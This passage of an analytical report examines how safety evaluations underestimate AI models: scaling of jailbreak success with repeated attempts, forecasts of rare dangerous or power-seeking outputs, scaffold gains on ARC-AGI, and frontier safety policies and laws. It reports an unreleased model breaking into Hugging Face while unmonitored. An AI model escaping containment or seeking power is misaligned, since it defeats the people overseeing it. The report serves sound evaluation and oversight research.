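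The test is less of a small-sample forecast than it seems, because Biroli fitted the law to more answers than the test used. The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per prompt, while the test used one answer to each of 10,000 variations. On the smaller model, the two laws also agreed up to about 300 variations, by which point the unbroken share was below one in a thousand, or less than one of the 400 prompts. A human audit of that model's answers found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. But the log-normal law also forecast better with the stricter judge's verdicts, which is more persuasive evidence for it.

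The choice of law matters more when requests vary widely in difficulty. Suppose that success probabilities are log-normal with a median of 1%, and that their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. That is close to the spread Biroli estimated for two of his five models. A Beta distribution with α = 0.37 and β = 10.2 gives almost the same results at 10 and 100 attempts, but the two then part:

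| Attempts per request | Unbroken share, Beta | Unbroken share, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 77% |
| 30 | 60% | 61% |
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.4% | 0.04% |

Up to 100 attempts, the Beta and log-normal curves differ by no more than about 2 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error from testing 159 requests. At 10,000 attempts, the Beta forecast leaves seven times as many requests unbroken as the log-normal forecast. If real success probabilities are closer to log-normal, this difference could explain why most of the forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low. Neither distribution accounts for requests that can never succeed, which would make forecasts too high.

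Researchers also disagree about whether attack success can switch to exponential growth. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that injecting adversarial text into a prompt can cause this. Biroli saw a similar switch in his data but attributes it to the limited number of prompts. Once only one prompt remains unbroken, the unbroken share falls as that prompt's (1 − p)^N, which is exponential whatever the overall distribution. Both explanations could be right, since the two studies used different attacks.

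### What the counts cannot determine

Different distributions can produce exactly the same counts, so a better curve would not fully solve the problem. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task determine pass@k up to k = n but generally not for larger k, even with unlimited tasks.

A small version of the construction uses three attempts per task. In one collection of tasks, the success probability p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in another, half of the tasks have p = 21.1% and the other half have p = 78.9%. In both collections, exactly a quarter of tasks have zero successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three, so an evaluator could not use these counts to tell the collections apart. After 30 attempts, however, 3.2% of tasks remain unsolved in the first collection and 0.04% in the second.

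Without any assumption about the distribution, the failure rate at k attempts is between the failure rate at n attempts and that rate raised to the power k/n. In the earlier example, 60% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts, so the success rate at 10,000 attempts could be anywhere from 40% to almost 100%. Knowing how many attempts succeeded on each request narrows the range, sometimes greatly.

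Singh and Singh calculated how much the uncertainty narrows with more attempts for four sets of results published by Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 samples per problem. With 16 attempts per problem, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst, Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on MATH fell to about 3%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so they exclude the ordinary sampling error of a real evaluation.

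Fitting a Beta distribution gives a single forecast but can hide this uncertainty. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth Beta curve cannot represent one isolated hard problem, and its forecast of the remaining failures was at least 85 times too low.

This also affects how evaluators should divide a limited number of attempts among requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests, but their simulated data did follow a Beta distribution. An evaluator who is unsure of the distribution learns more about the hard cases by making more attempts on fewer requests.

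### Forecasting rare behaviour across many queries

A deployed model receives many different queries, and its developer may want to know whether any will produce a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

Because the riskiest queries matter most, the method uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring higher. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, predicts such a line for many distributions. Extending the line gives the score that one query in n should exceed, which implies that −log p for that query falls as a power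 of n.

For example, suppose evaluators estimate, perhaps without having seen a single dangerous answer, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability falls from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

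Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed by a lot.

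The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline. This doesn't contradict Biroli, who assumes that p is log-normal, because the baseline assumes that −log p is log-normal and is fitted to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For the most extreme prompt, these forecasts were off by 5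 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales because a billion queries are only slightly further along the logarithmic axis. But a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tested. Any error in the slope produces a larger forecast error over that distance, and they estimate the slope from only ten points.

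The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. A developer can come close to this by testing on past usage, but attackers adapt to the model and users find new applications. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when queries change in these ways, but the results of Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker suggest that the change can be large.

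### Extending token curves

Forecasts for a larger token budget have less theoretical support, because the formula for repeated attempts does not apply to one long run. Researchers mostly have to extrapolate from the roughly logarithmic gains they have measured. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports such gains in two simulated attacks, with no plateau in the tested range.

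Such a line can't continue indefinitely, because success rates can't exceed 100%. AISI's example rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, and extending that line would give 100% at about 400 billion. At the average price AISI paid, a run of that length would cost roughly $80,000, which a well-funded attacker could afford. Measurements up to 50 million tokens don't show whether the real curve bends at 30%, at 90% or somewhere in between.

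Evaluators can get the lower part of the curve without new runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs by security agents and calculates what each would have achieved with a smaller budget. This compares the same model on the same run, but it can't show what a larger budget would have achieved. DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from more spending on the security benchmark Cybench because the researchers had capped its runs at a low limit.

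The slope also changes with the task. On Cybench, success rose with spending, but on a benchmark of defensive security work the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, used about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek agents. An older model's slope is not a reliable guide to a newer one's either. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, finds that newer models score higher at a given token budget and can use larger budgets. But it finds no consistent trend in how much they gain per token, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found larger gains for newer models on some benchmarks.

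Some limits seem to be real. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) followed 3,166 questions about images through five series of models as compute increased, partly because the models got larger. In about 34% of the combinations of question and series, accuracy was still low at the highest compute tested. If accuracy is low but above zero, a user with a verifier might still find a correct answer by sampling.

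A flat curve is also specific to the method that produced it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates ceilings by fitting curves that have already levelled off. It projects these curves 50 steps ahead and to infinity, but its check against held-out data supports forecasts only about nine steps ahead. It describes each ceiling as the limit of one sampling process, so other prompts might exceed it.

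The forecasts of repeated attempts and rare behaviour have at least been tested out of sample, over one to three orders of magnitude. AISI's token curves cover a similar range, but they show measurements at each budget rather than forecasts from smaller ones that later runs confirmed. A useful test would be to fit a curve to runs of up to 1 million tokens, publish the forecast for 100 million, and only then do the longer runs.

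Several researchers want evaluators to make such projections anyway. Tommaso Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026) argued that a model that looks safe in a limited test may be unsafe once attackers use as much computation as is economically worthwhile. They might generate many variants of a prompt or use other models to improve their attacks. At the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Noam Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* called for compute curves in place of single scores, as AISI does.

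Cerruti's proposal goes beyond what the tested methods can do. An economic limit is easy to include. For example, if a success is worth $1 million to an attacker and an attempt costs $10, even a one-in-50,000 chance per attempt is worth pursuing. It is harder to account for an attacker who learns from failed attempts. The formulas of Feng and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues require each attempt to be an independent draw with the same chance of success, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve on earlier failures. If the attacker does improve, the chance of success per attempt rises during the search, and forecasts based on the first hundred attempts will probably be too low.

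## What users and outside developers found after release

Evaluators can look at what users have already achieved with a released model, as well as forecast what later users will achieve. Users don't hold conditions fixed, so a better result after release is clear evidence about search only if someone measured the model beforehand, the later system used the same weights, and the two tests are similar enough to compare. The cases that come closest to meeting these requirements are from puzzle benchmarks.

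### Beating the published score on ARC-AGI-2

Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task. The start-up Poetiq built a scaffold around the same model and scored 54% at about $31 a task, a result that ARC Prize verified. The scaffold worked outside the model, so the weights did not change.

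In scaffolds of this kind, the model writes a program for the rule, and the software runs it on the example pairs and returns any mismatches to the model, which tries again. The example pairs serve as a verifier, though an imperfect one, because a wrong program can fit all of them. Poetiq also ran several of these searches in parallel and combined their results, according to Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026).

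Google also had a slower reasoning mode that used more computation, Gemini 3 Deep Think. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports a score of 45% for it at $77.16 a problem. An outside company thus scored higher with a Google model than Google's own slow mode did, for less than half the price. Deep Think may not use exactly the same weights as Gemini 3 Pro, so the rise from 31% to 54% is the better measure of what the scaffold added.

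The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24% on this benchmark for only $0.20 a task, but its model was trained further during the test, so the result is not a case of search on a frozen model.

Symbolica, a company that sells agent software, compared three models with and without its own scaffold, Agentica. The scaffold gives the model a persistent Python workspace and lets it start helper copies of itself. The last column, calculated from Symbolica's scores, shows the share of the model's failures that the scaffold removed.

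| Model | Score alone | Score in Agentica | Cost per task | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 49.6% | $1.37 to $10.40 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 70.3% | $2.05 to $5.03 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 85.3% | $3.81 to $6.94 | 30% |

The gain falls from 21 points for Opus 4.5 to 6 for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 had far fewer failures left to remove, and the scaffold removed the same share of them. The smaller gain therefore does not by itself show that newer models benefit less from search. The scaffold also increased the cost much less for Opus 4.6.

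The GPT-5.2 row is the least certain. Symbolica's main comparison uses a score of 59.8% on 107 of the 120 tasks, while the score on the full set is 53.3%. Both scores equal about 64 solved tasks, so the full-set score counts the other 13 as failures. If the model was not fairly tested on those 13, the gain is closer to 10 points than 17. In the Opus 4.5 comparison, the runs differ in how long the model was allowed to reason as well as in the scaffold.

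All three comparisons use public tasks, which developers can study while they build their scaffolds. Poetiq's later score of 75% with GPT-5.2, reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), also comes from public tasks. Poetiq's 54% is stronger evidence because it comes from ARC Prize's semi-private set, whose tasks are unpublished. ARC Prize says the scaffolds it has seen are specific to one domain, so a 23-point gain on grid puzzles doesn't imply a similar gain elsewhere.

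### Better scores for less money on ARC-AGI-3

The next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Official scores were close to zero at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

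These models may have been able to play such games, though a reader could easily have concluded otherwise. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had already reported 36% on the public games with an older model, Opus 4.6, in the Agentica scaffold, at a cost of $1,005. Without the scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at a cost of $8,900. Nobody had verified the 36%, but tuning to the public games seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

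Claude Opus 5 shows a similar jump. ARC Prize measured it at about 30%, while NVIDIA reports 100% on the public games with its agent AVO. AVO keeps a memory of earlier work and has a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, since the reasoning settings and much else also differed. VISTA, another outside system, completed every public level with Opus 5, so the result does not depend on one company's software.

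The cleanest comparison is in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where ARC Prize ran the same model on the semi-private games in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. With the second scaffold, the score at the highest reasoning setting rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. At the low setting, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%, and the cost also fell.

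More computation cannot explain these gains, because the standard scaffold discarded the model's earlier reasoning and made it use tokens to work things out again. ARC Prize keeps this scaffold because it gives every company's model the same plain interface.

### Ciphers and cryptography

Tasks outside benchmarks usually have no earlier score to compare with. In autumn 2026, people began solving historical ciphers with general-purpose models. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about code-breaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked the solution, said that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

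Claude Fable 5.1 solved a shorter puzzle, two lines of 32 numbers each from a book published in 1653. This took less than a day according to Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, and 44 minutes according to Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*. Schneier, a security expert, thinks the result fits a pattern in which AI does well at tasks that need a lot of searching and testing. A reader of his blog linked to a claimed refutation of the solution. A solution to such a short message is harder to confirm than a solution to Church's two dozen lines, because more than one reading may fit.

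Long ciphers suit search well because a wrong key usually produces nonsense, so failed attempts are easy to detect. Church thought AI's main contribution was persistence. But the solutions are weak evidence that search drew new abilities out of old weights. They appeared soon after new models did, and Breen (2026) says in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that models could not have contributed to history in this way even the year before. Separating the effect of search from that of newer models would require giving an older model the same ciphers and the same six hours.

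Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* is a better example of search after release, because it identifies one model and gives the cost. Researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, some time after its launch, to find improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affects systems in use. Anthropic estimates that each result cost roughly $100,000, about 10,000 times what AISI paid for an average run at its limit of 50 million tokens. An evaluation with an ordinary budget would almost certainly have missed both attacks.

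The AES attack is stronger evidence of the model's own ability than the HAWK attack. A researcher worked with the model on HAWK for a week and deserves some of the credit. For AES, another researcher built a scaffold, and the model then found the attack by itself. There is no measurement from before the launch for either attack, and the model might have succeeded at lower cost if someone had tried.

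### The missing failures

Poetiq's single verified success is enough to show that 31% was not Gemini 3 Pro's limit. It is very weak evidence of how often published scores understate what a model can do by that much. Poetiq, Symbolica and NVIDIA all had a commercial reason to announce a gain, and a company whose scaffold added nothing would probably not have published the result. Without knowing how many teams tried, we can't estimate from the announced gains how often a scaffold helps.

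Tomokiyo's list is more informative than most such cases because it also includes the failures. He says some hard ciphers remain and may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data for them. But nobody knows how many people tried each cipher, with which models, or for how long, so the share solved is like a pass@k score with an unknown k.

### An audit of published evaluations

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) avoided this selection problem by starting from the whole research literature. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. A language model extracted the details, mostly from abstracts, because the full text was available for only 4,766 papers.

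The term "publication elicitation gap" refers to the difference between what these papers tested and what the AI systems of the time could do. A paper contributes to the gap if it tests an old model, tests a weaker version when a stronger one from the same family is available, or leaves out how it ran the model, including the reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

The headline number reflects only the choice of model. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model available at the time of the test. The median gap over 12,668 papers is 10.45 points, although the abstract still gives an earlier figure of 10.85. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

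The 10.45-point gap excludes any effect of weak search, so a paper that gave the best model of its day one attempt, with no tools and no reasoning, would have a gap of zero. The gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and fewer than one in five of the full texts gives a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. If they assume no delay, the median rises to 14.84, and with a delay of a year it falls to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state a date and have a usable model score, the median is 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than most, but a typical gap well below 10 points seems quite possible.

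The audit can only count what papers disclose about search. Of the 524 full-text papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21% reported whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of papers with tool-capable models reported on tool use. Researchers may have used these features without reporting it, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how much performance was lost.

Gringras and Salahshoor try to estimate the loss on one benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, by reducing Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps, such as using a weaker scaffold. Three of the steps are based on direct measurements, but all three switch to an older model. The other six are estimates from the nearest public comparisons. The audit therefore gives good evidence that papers test outdated models, but it doesn't show how much better those same models could have done.

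### Spending as much as a person would

Joel Becker of METR argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that weak search lowers scores on many benchmarks. He objects that benchmarks allow AI systems far less labour than the people they are compared with. He thinks a system should be able to keep using tokens until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until the tokens cost more than paying a person to do the same task.

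His best evidence comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research-engineering tasks. He and his colleagues expected scores to level off as they allowed more attempts, but further data kept showing gains. Scores do usually level off within a single long attempt. Many short attempts avoid this because the tasks generally show the agent its score, so a scaffold can keep the best result.

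Other examples rest more on judgement. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small model, but several stop after two to four hours, and longer runs tend to score higher. That may be because better agents work for longer, in which case forcing the others to continue would help less. On PaperBench, people had four times as long as the agents and scored about twice as high. Becker acknowledges that the best agents of the time stopped improving after a few hours, so more time would have helped them little. He expects newer models to use extra time better.

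The cost comparison is easiest to test on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Each task would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while running an agent costs at most a few dollars. Suppose the person costs $300 and the agent $3. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists that model's price as $50 per million output tokens, so $300 buys up to 6 million tokens, a modest budget by AISI's standards.

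Equal spending would then mean a hundredfold increase. Among the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues tested, FrontierMath had the steepest slope, and at that slope the increase would add about 24 points. At the HealthBench slope, it would add almost nothing. Becker suggests that recent models might saturate WeirdML with such a budget. Even at the FrontierMath slope, only models that already score above roughly 75% would do so. The weaker claim in his title, that scores would be much higher, is plausible if WeirdML resembles FrontierMath, but he cites no run at that price.

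Equal spending also doesn't guarantee that a test is fair to the model. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. If Symbolica's totals cover the 25 public games, Opus 4.6 without a scaffold cost about $356 a game, roughly 20 times what a person was paid for completing one, and scored almost nothing. In Agentica, it cost about $40 a game and scored 36%.

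## What developers' policies and laws require of evaluators

Poetiq and Symbolica chose their own search budgets, and developers who test models before release mostly do the same. The main constraint on these developers is a frontier safety policy, which they write themselves. It sets out which capabilities a company considers dangerous, how the company will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one.

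*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades twelve of the policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, also finds that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. Both what a company promises about elicitation and what it leaves out can therefore acquire legal weight.

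### How Anthropic's policy lost its numbers

According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2023 version called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer, meaning a model had to be far enough below a dangerous threshold that substantial further scaling would not take it across. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with general requirements. The current version has neither the figures nor the requirements.

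| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | 1% of compute | Match the expected efforts of potential adversaries | Silent |
| Safety margin | Sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how scaling and new research would change results | Silent |
| Repeat assessment | Every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements | A report every three to six months on all publicly deployed models |

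The July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, also does not mention token budgets or scaffolds. It commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and to publishing the evaluation results it relied on.

Anthropic dropped the numbers because particular methods go out of date and because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In a 2024 review, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations under the first policy had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N or step-by-step prompting, and that those in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, though it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. One round of tests had finished three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation, so Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds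 to six months to avoid rushing them.

These are good arguments against a fixed percentage, since a team can use 1% of compute on a bad scaffold and learn very little. They are not good arguments against the 2024 standard, because "match the adversary" doesn't specify a technique and so can't go out of date in the same way. The current policy instead calls for strong arguments that risk is low. Anthropic admits the drawback that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

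The policy sets no minimum size for a test, so an outsider can't use it to object that a particular test was too small. This doesn't show that Anthropic tests badly. The company searches hard when it wants to, and spent $20,000 looking for flaws in OpenBSD. It also keeps separate documents for legal requirements such as SB 53.

Each of Anthropic's reports covers every publicly deployed model, so a frozen model is reviewed again even though its weights haven't changed. Between reports, Anthropic promises extra analyses only for new models that are significantly more capable, or for internal models that pose significantly greater risks. A new scaffold for a model already released doesn't require one. If someone published a scaffold the day after a report that produced a gain on a dangerous task equivalent to Poetiq's 23 points, the policy would allow Anthropic to wait up to six months before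 addressing it.

### Budgets implied by the thresholds

Two of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy have implications for how much to spend on inference. One concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what they cost. Evaluators could turn that into an inference budget. If a day of a researcher's work costs $1,000, they should let the model use up to $5,000 of computation on the same work before concluding that it has failed. This resembles Becker's proposal of equal spending, but allows up to five times as much for the model as for the researcher.

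The other threshold concerns new biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recently trained PhDs. Such a team could afford far more inference than a typical evaluation uses, but the policy doesn't specify how much of this spending evaluators should try to reproduce.

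Anthropic has set a clearer standard for attacks on its safeguards. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. This standard compares search effort with what outsiders achieved, so it should stay useful as techniques change. An equivalent standard for capabilities would require evaluators to do as well as the best outside scaffold for the same model. Bounty hunters are a limited standard, however, because state-sponsored teams may be more capable, which is partly why Anthropic set the goal.

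### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical capability requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI asks evaluators to use the best available scaffolds to approximate what the attacker they envision could get out of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, highlights a passage in which OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. This passage addresses later search more explicitly than anything in Anthropic's current commitments, though a lower bound doesn't determine how large a margin to leave above it.

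OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that better reasoning lets the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated evaluations that can keep up. Experts also carry out slower "deep dives". The division makes sense, but tests that run often have to use few tokens, so large token budgets would have to go to the deep dives, which OpenAI does less often.

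*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework. During testing, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might have a Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin doesn't say whether a larger search beforehand would have corrected the estimate, but the episode shows that underestimating a model can have consequences before anyone outside the company uses it.

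On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this threshold as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This definition includes the scaffold in the capability, so a test without good tools could not show that a model falls below the threshold.

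Much of what OpenAI has added since August concerns controlling a model rather than measuring its limits. The company now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and was still writing the framework for this in late September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is organised by stage. Researchers contain models in sandboxes, the company tests the models' alignment and watches them closely during internal use, and it adds protection against misuse when it releases them. The stages follow changes in who can use the model, so no new stage begins when outsiders build a better scaffold a year after release, although monitoring might reveal what people do with it.

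Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model would need extra protection. In *Frontier Safety*, the company promises to involve outside parties where required or appropriate, and to have protocols for detecting these levels throughout a model's life. This is helpful because it doesn't confine testing to the weeks before a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. If that is right, the company would also be the main judge of whether it had searched hard enough.

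Published results seldom include enough detail for readers to check them. Most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined did not disclose a token limit. Anthropic's system cards give curves for repeated prompt injections, which shows that a developer can publish more than a single score. Anthropic is similarly candid about uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report's case on misalignment begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

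### Duties to test and duties to publish

The EU comes closest to requiring search by law. Its AI Act obliges companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools, and to match what realistic attackers could do. They also agree to give evaluators enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, and to allow for under-elicitation in their safety margins.

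The Code sets no number of tokens or dollars, so its requirements resemble Anthropic's 2024 standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, so Anthropic kept a similar commitment in Europe when it removed that standard from its own policy in 2026. The European commitment is to a regulator and is harder for the public to check.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law. Unlike OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, it uses legal thresholds for training compute. Under the EU rules, OpenAI will reassess its model reports at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Like Anthropic's reports, these reassessments give the company a regular occasion to re-examine a model whose weights have not changed.

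American state laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but lets them choose their methods. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. California allows 15 days for such reports.

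A duty to follow a published policy is only as strict as the policy. If a company promises to test each model with 50 million tokens per task and uses 5 million, it has broken its promise, but it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "significant effort". This gives developers a reason to be vague, because only specific commitments increase their legal exposure.

Illinois's SB 315 may partly correct this. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its effect will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of its scaling policy, but limits it to whether the company followed its procedures. Such a review could confirm that a test took place without assessing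 whether the testers tried hard enough.

Anthropic's provisions for external review of its risk reports go further. Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead, and they comment publicly on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so they could object to a small token budget. But the policy requires this review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

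### A $100 test and a $10 million attacker

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the usual safety tests are far too small. He estimates that one typically costs less than $100, while a state could spend $10 million on inference, the sum in the title of Machine Heart's *Can a $10 Million Inference Budget Uncover AI's Real Upper Limit?*. Brown wants preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of computation, and he wants evaluators to project their compute curves to budgets they can't afford to test.

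A budget of $10 million is 100,000 times the budget of a $100 test. At the $10 that AISI paid for an average run of 50 million tokens, $100 buys ten attempts and $10 million buys a million. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26% per attempt, but an attacker needs a rate of only three in a million to have a 95% chance of at least one success in a million independent attempts. A $100 test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the attacker Brown has in mind would succeed, unless there are other reasons to think the task is beyond the model.

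Projection would only partly help. A factor of 100,000 is five orders of magnitude, and researchers have tested forecasts of repeated attempts over one to three. For longer runs, the outcome depends heavily on the task. Extending the FrontierMath slope over five orders of magnitude would add 60 percentage points, while extending the HealthBench slope would add half a point, and neither slope is likely to stay constant over that range. A projected curve would therefore need a wide band of uncertainty, running from near zero to near certainty for some tasks, but it would represent what evaluators know more fairly than a single score.

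The "Inference Gap" paper at ICML 2026 more modestly proposes that evaluations declare their inference budgets. Doing so takes little effort, and it lets evaluators report a failure as "the model did not do this in five attempts of 10 million tokens" instead of "the model cannot do this". Readers can then compare those limits with what an attacker could afford. For a best-of-N or agent test, a useful declaration would also have to cover the number of attempts, the scaffold and any feedback, since each can matter as much as tokens.

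METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for smaller developers, already includes some of these elements. A company that adopts it promises to try several agent scaffolds so that it doesn't underestimate its models, to set its warning scores conservatively, and to forecast how much training compute a model would need to cross those scores. Brown in effect proposes the same kind of forecast for inference compute.

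### Cost, comparability and decisions

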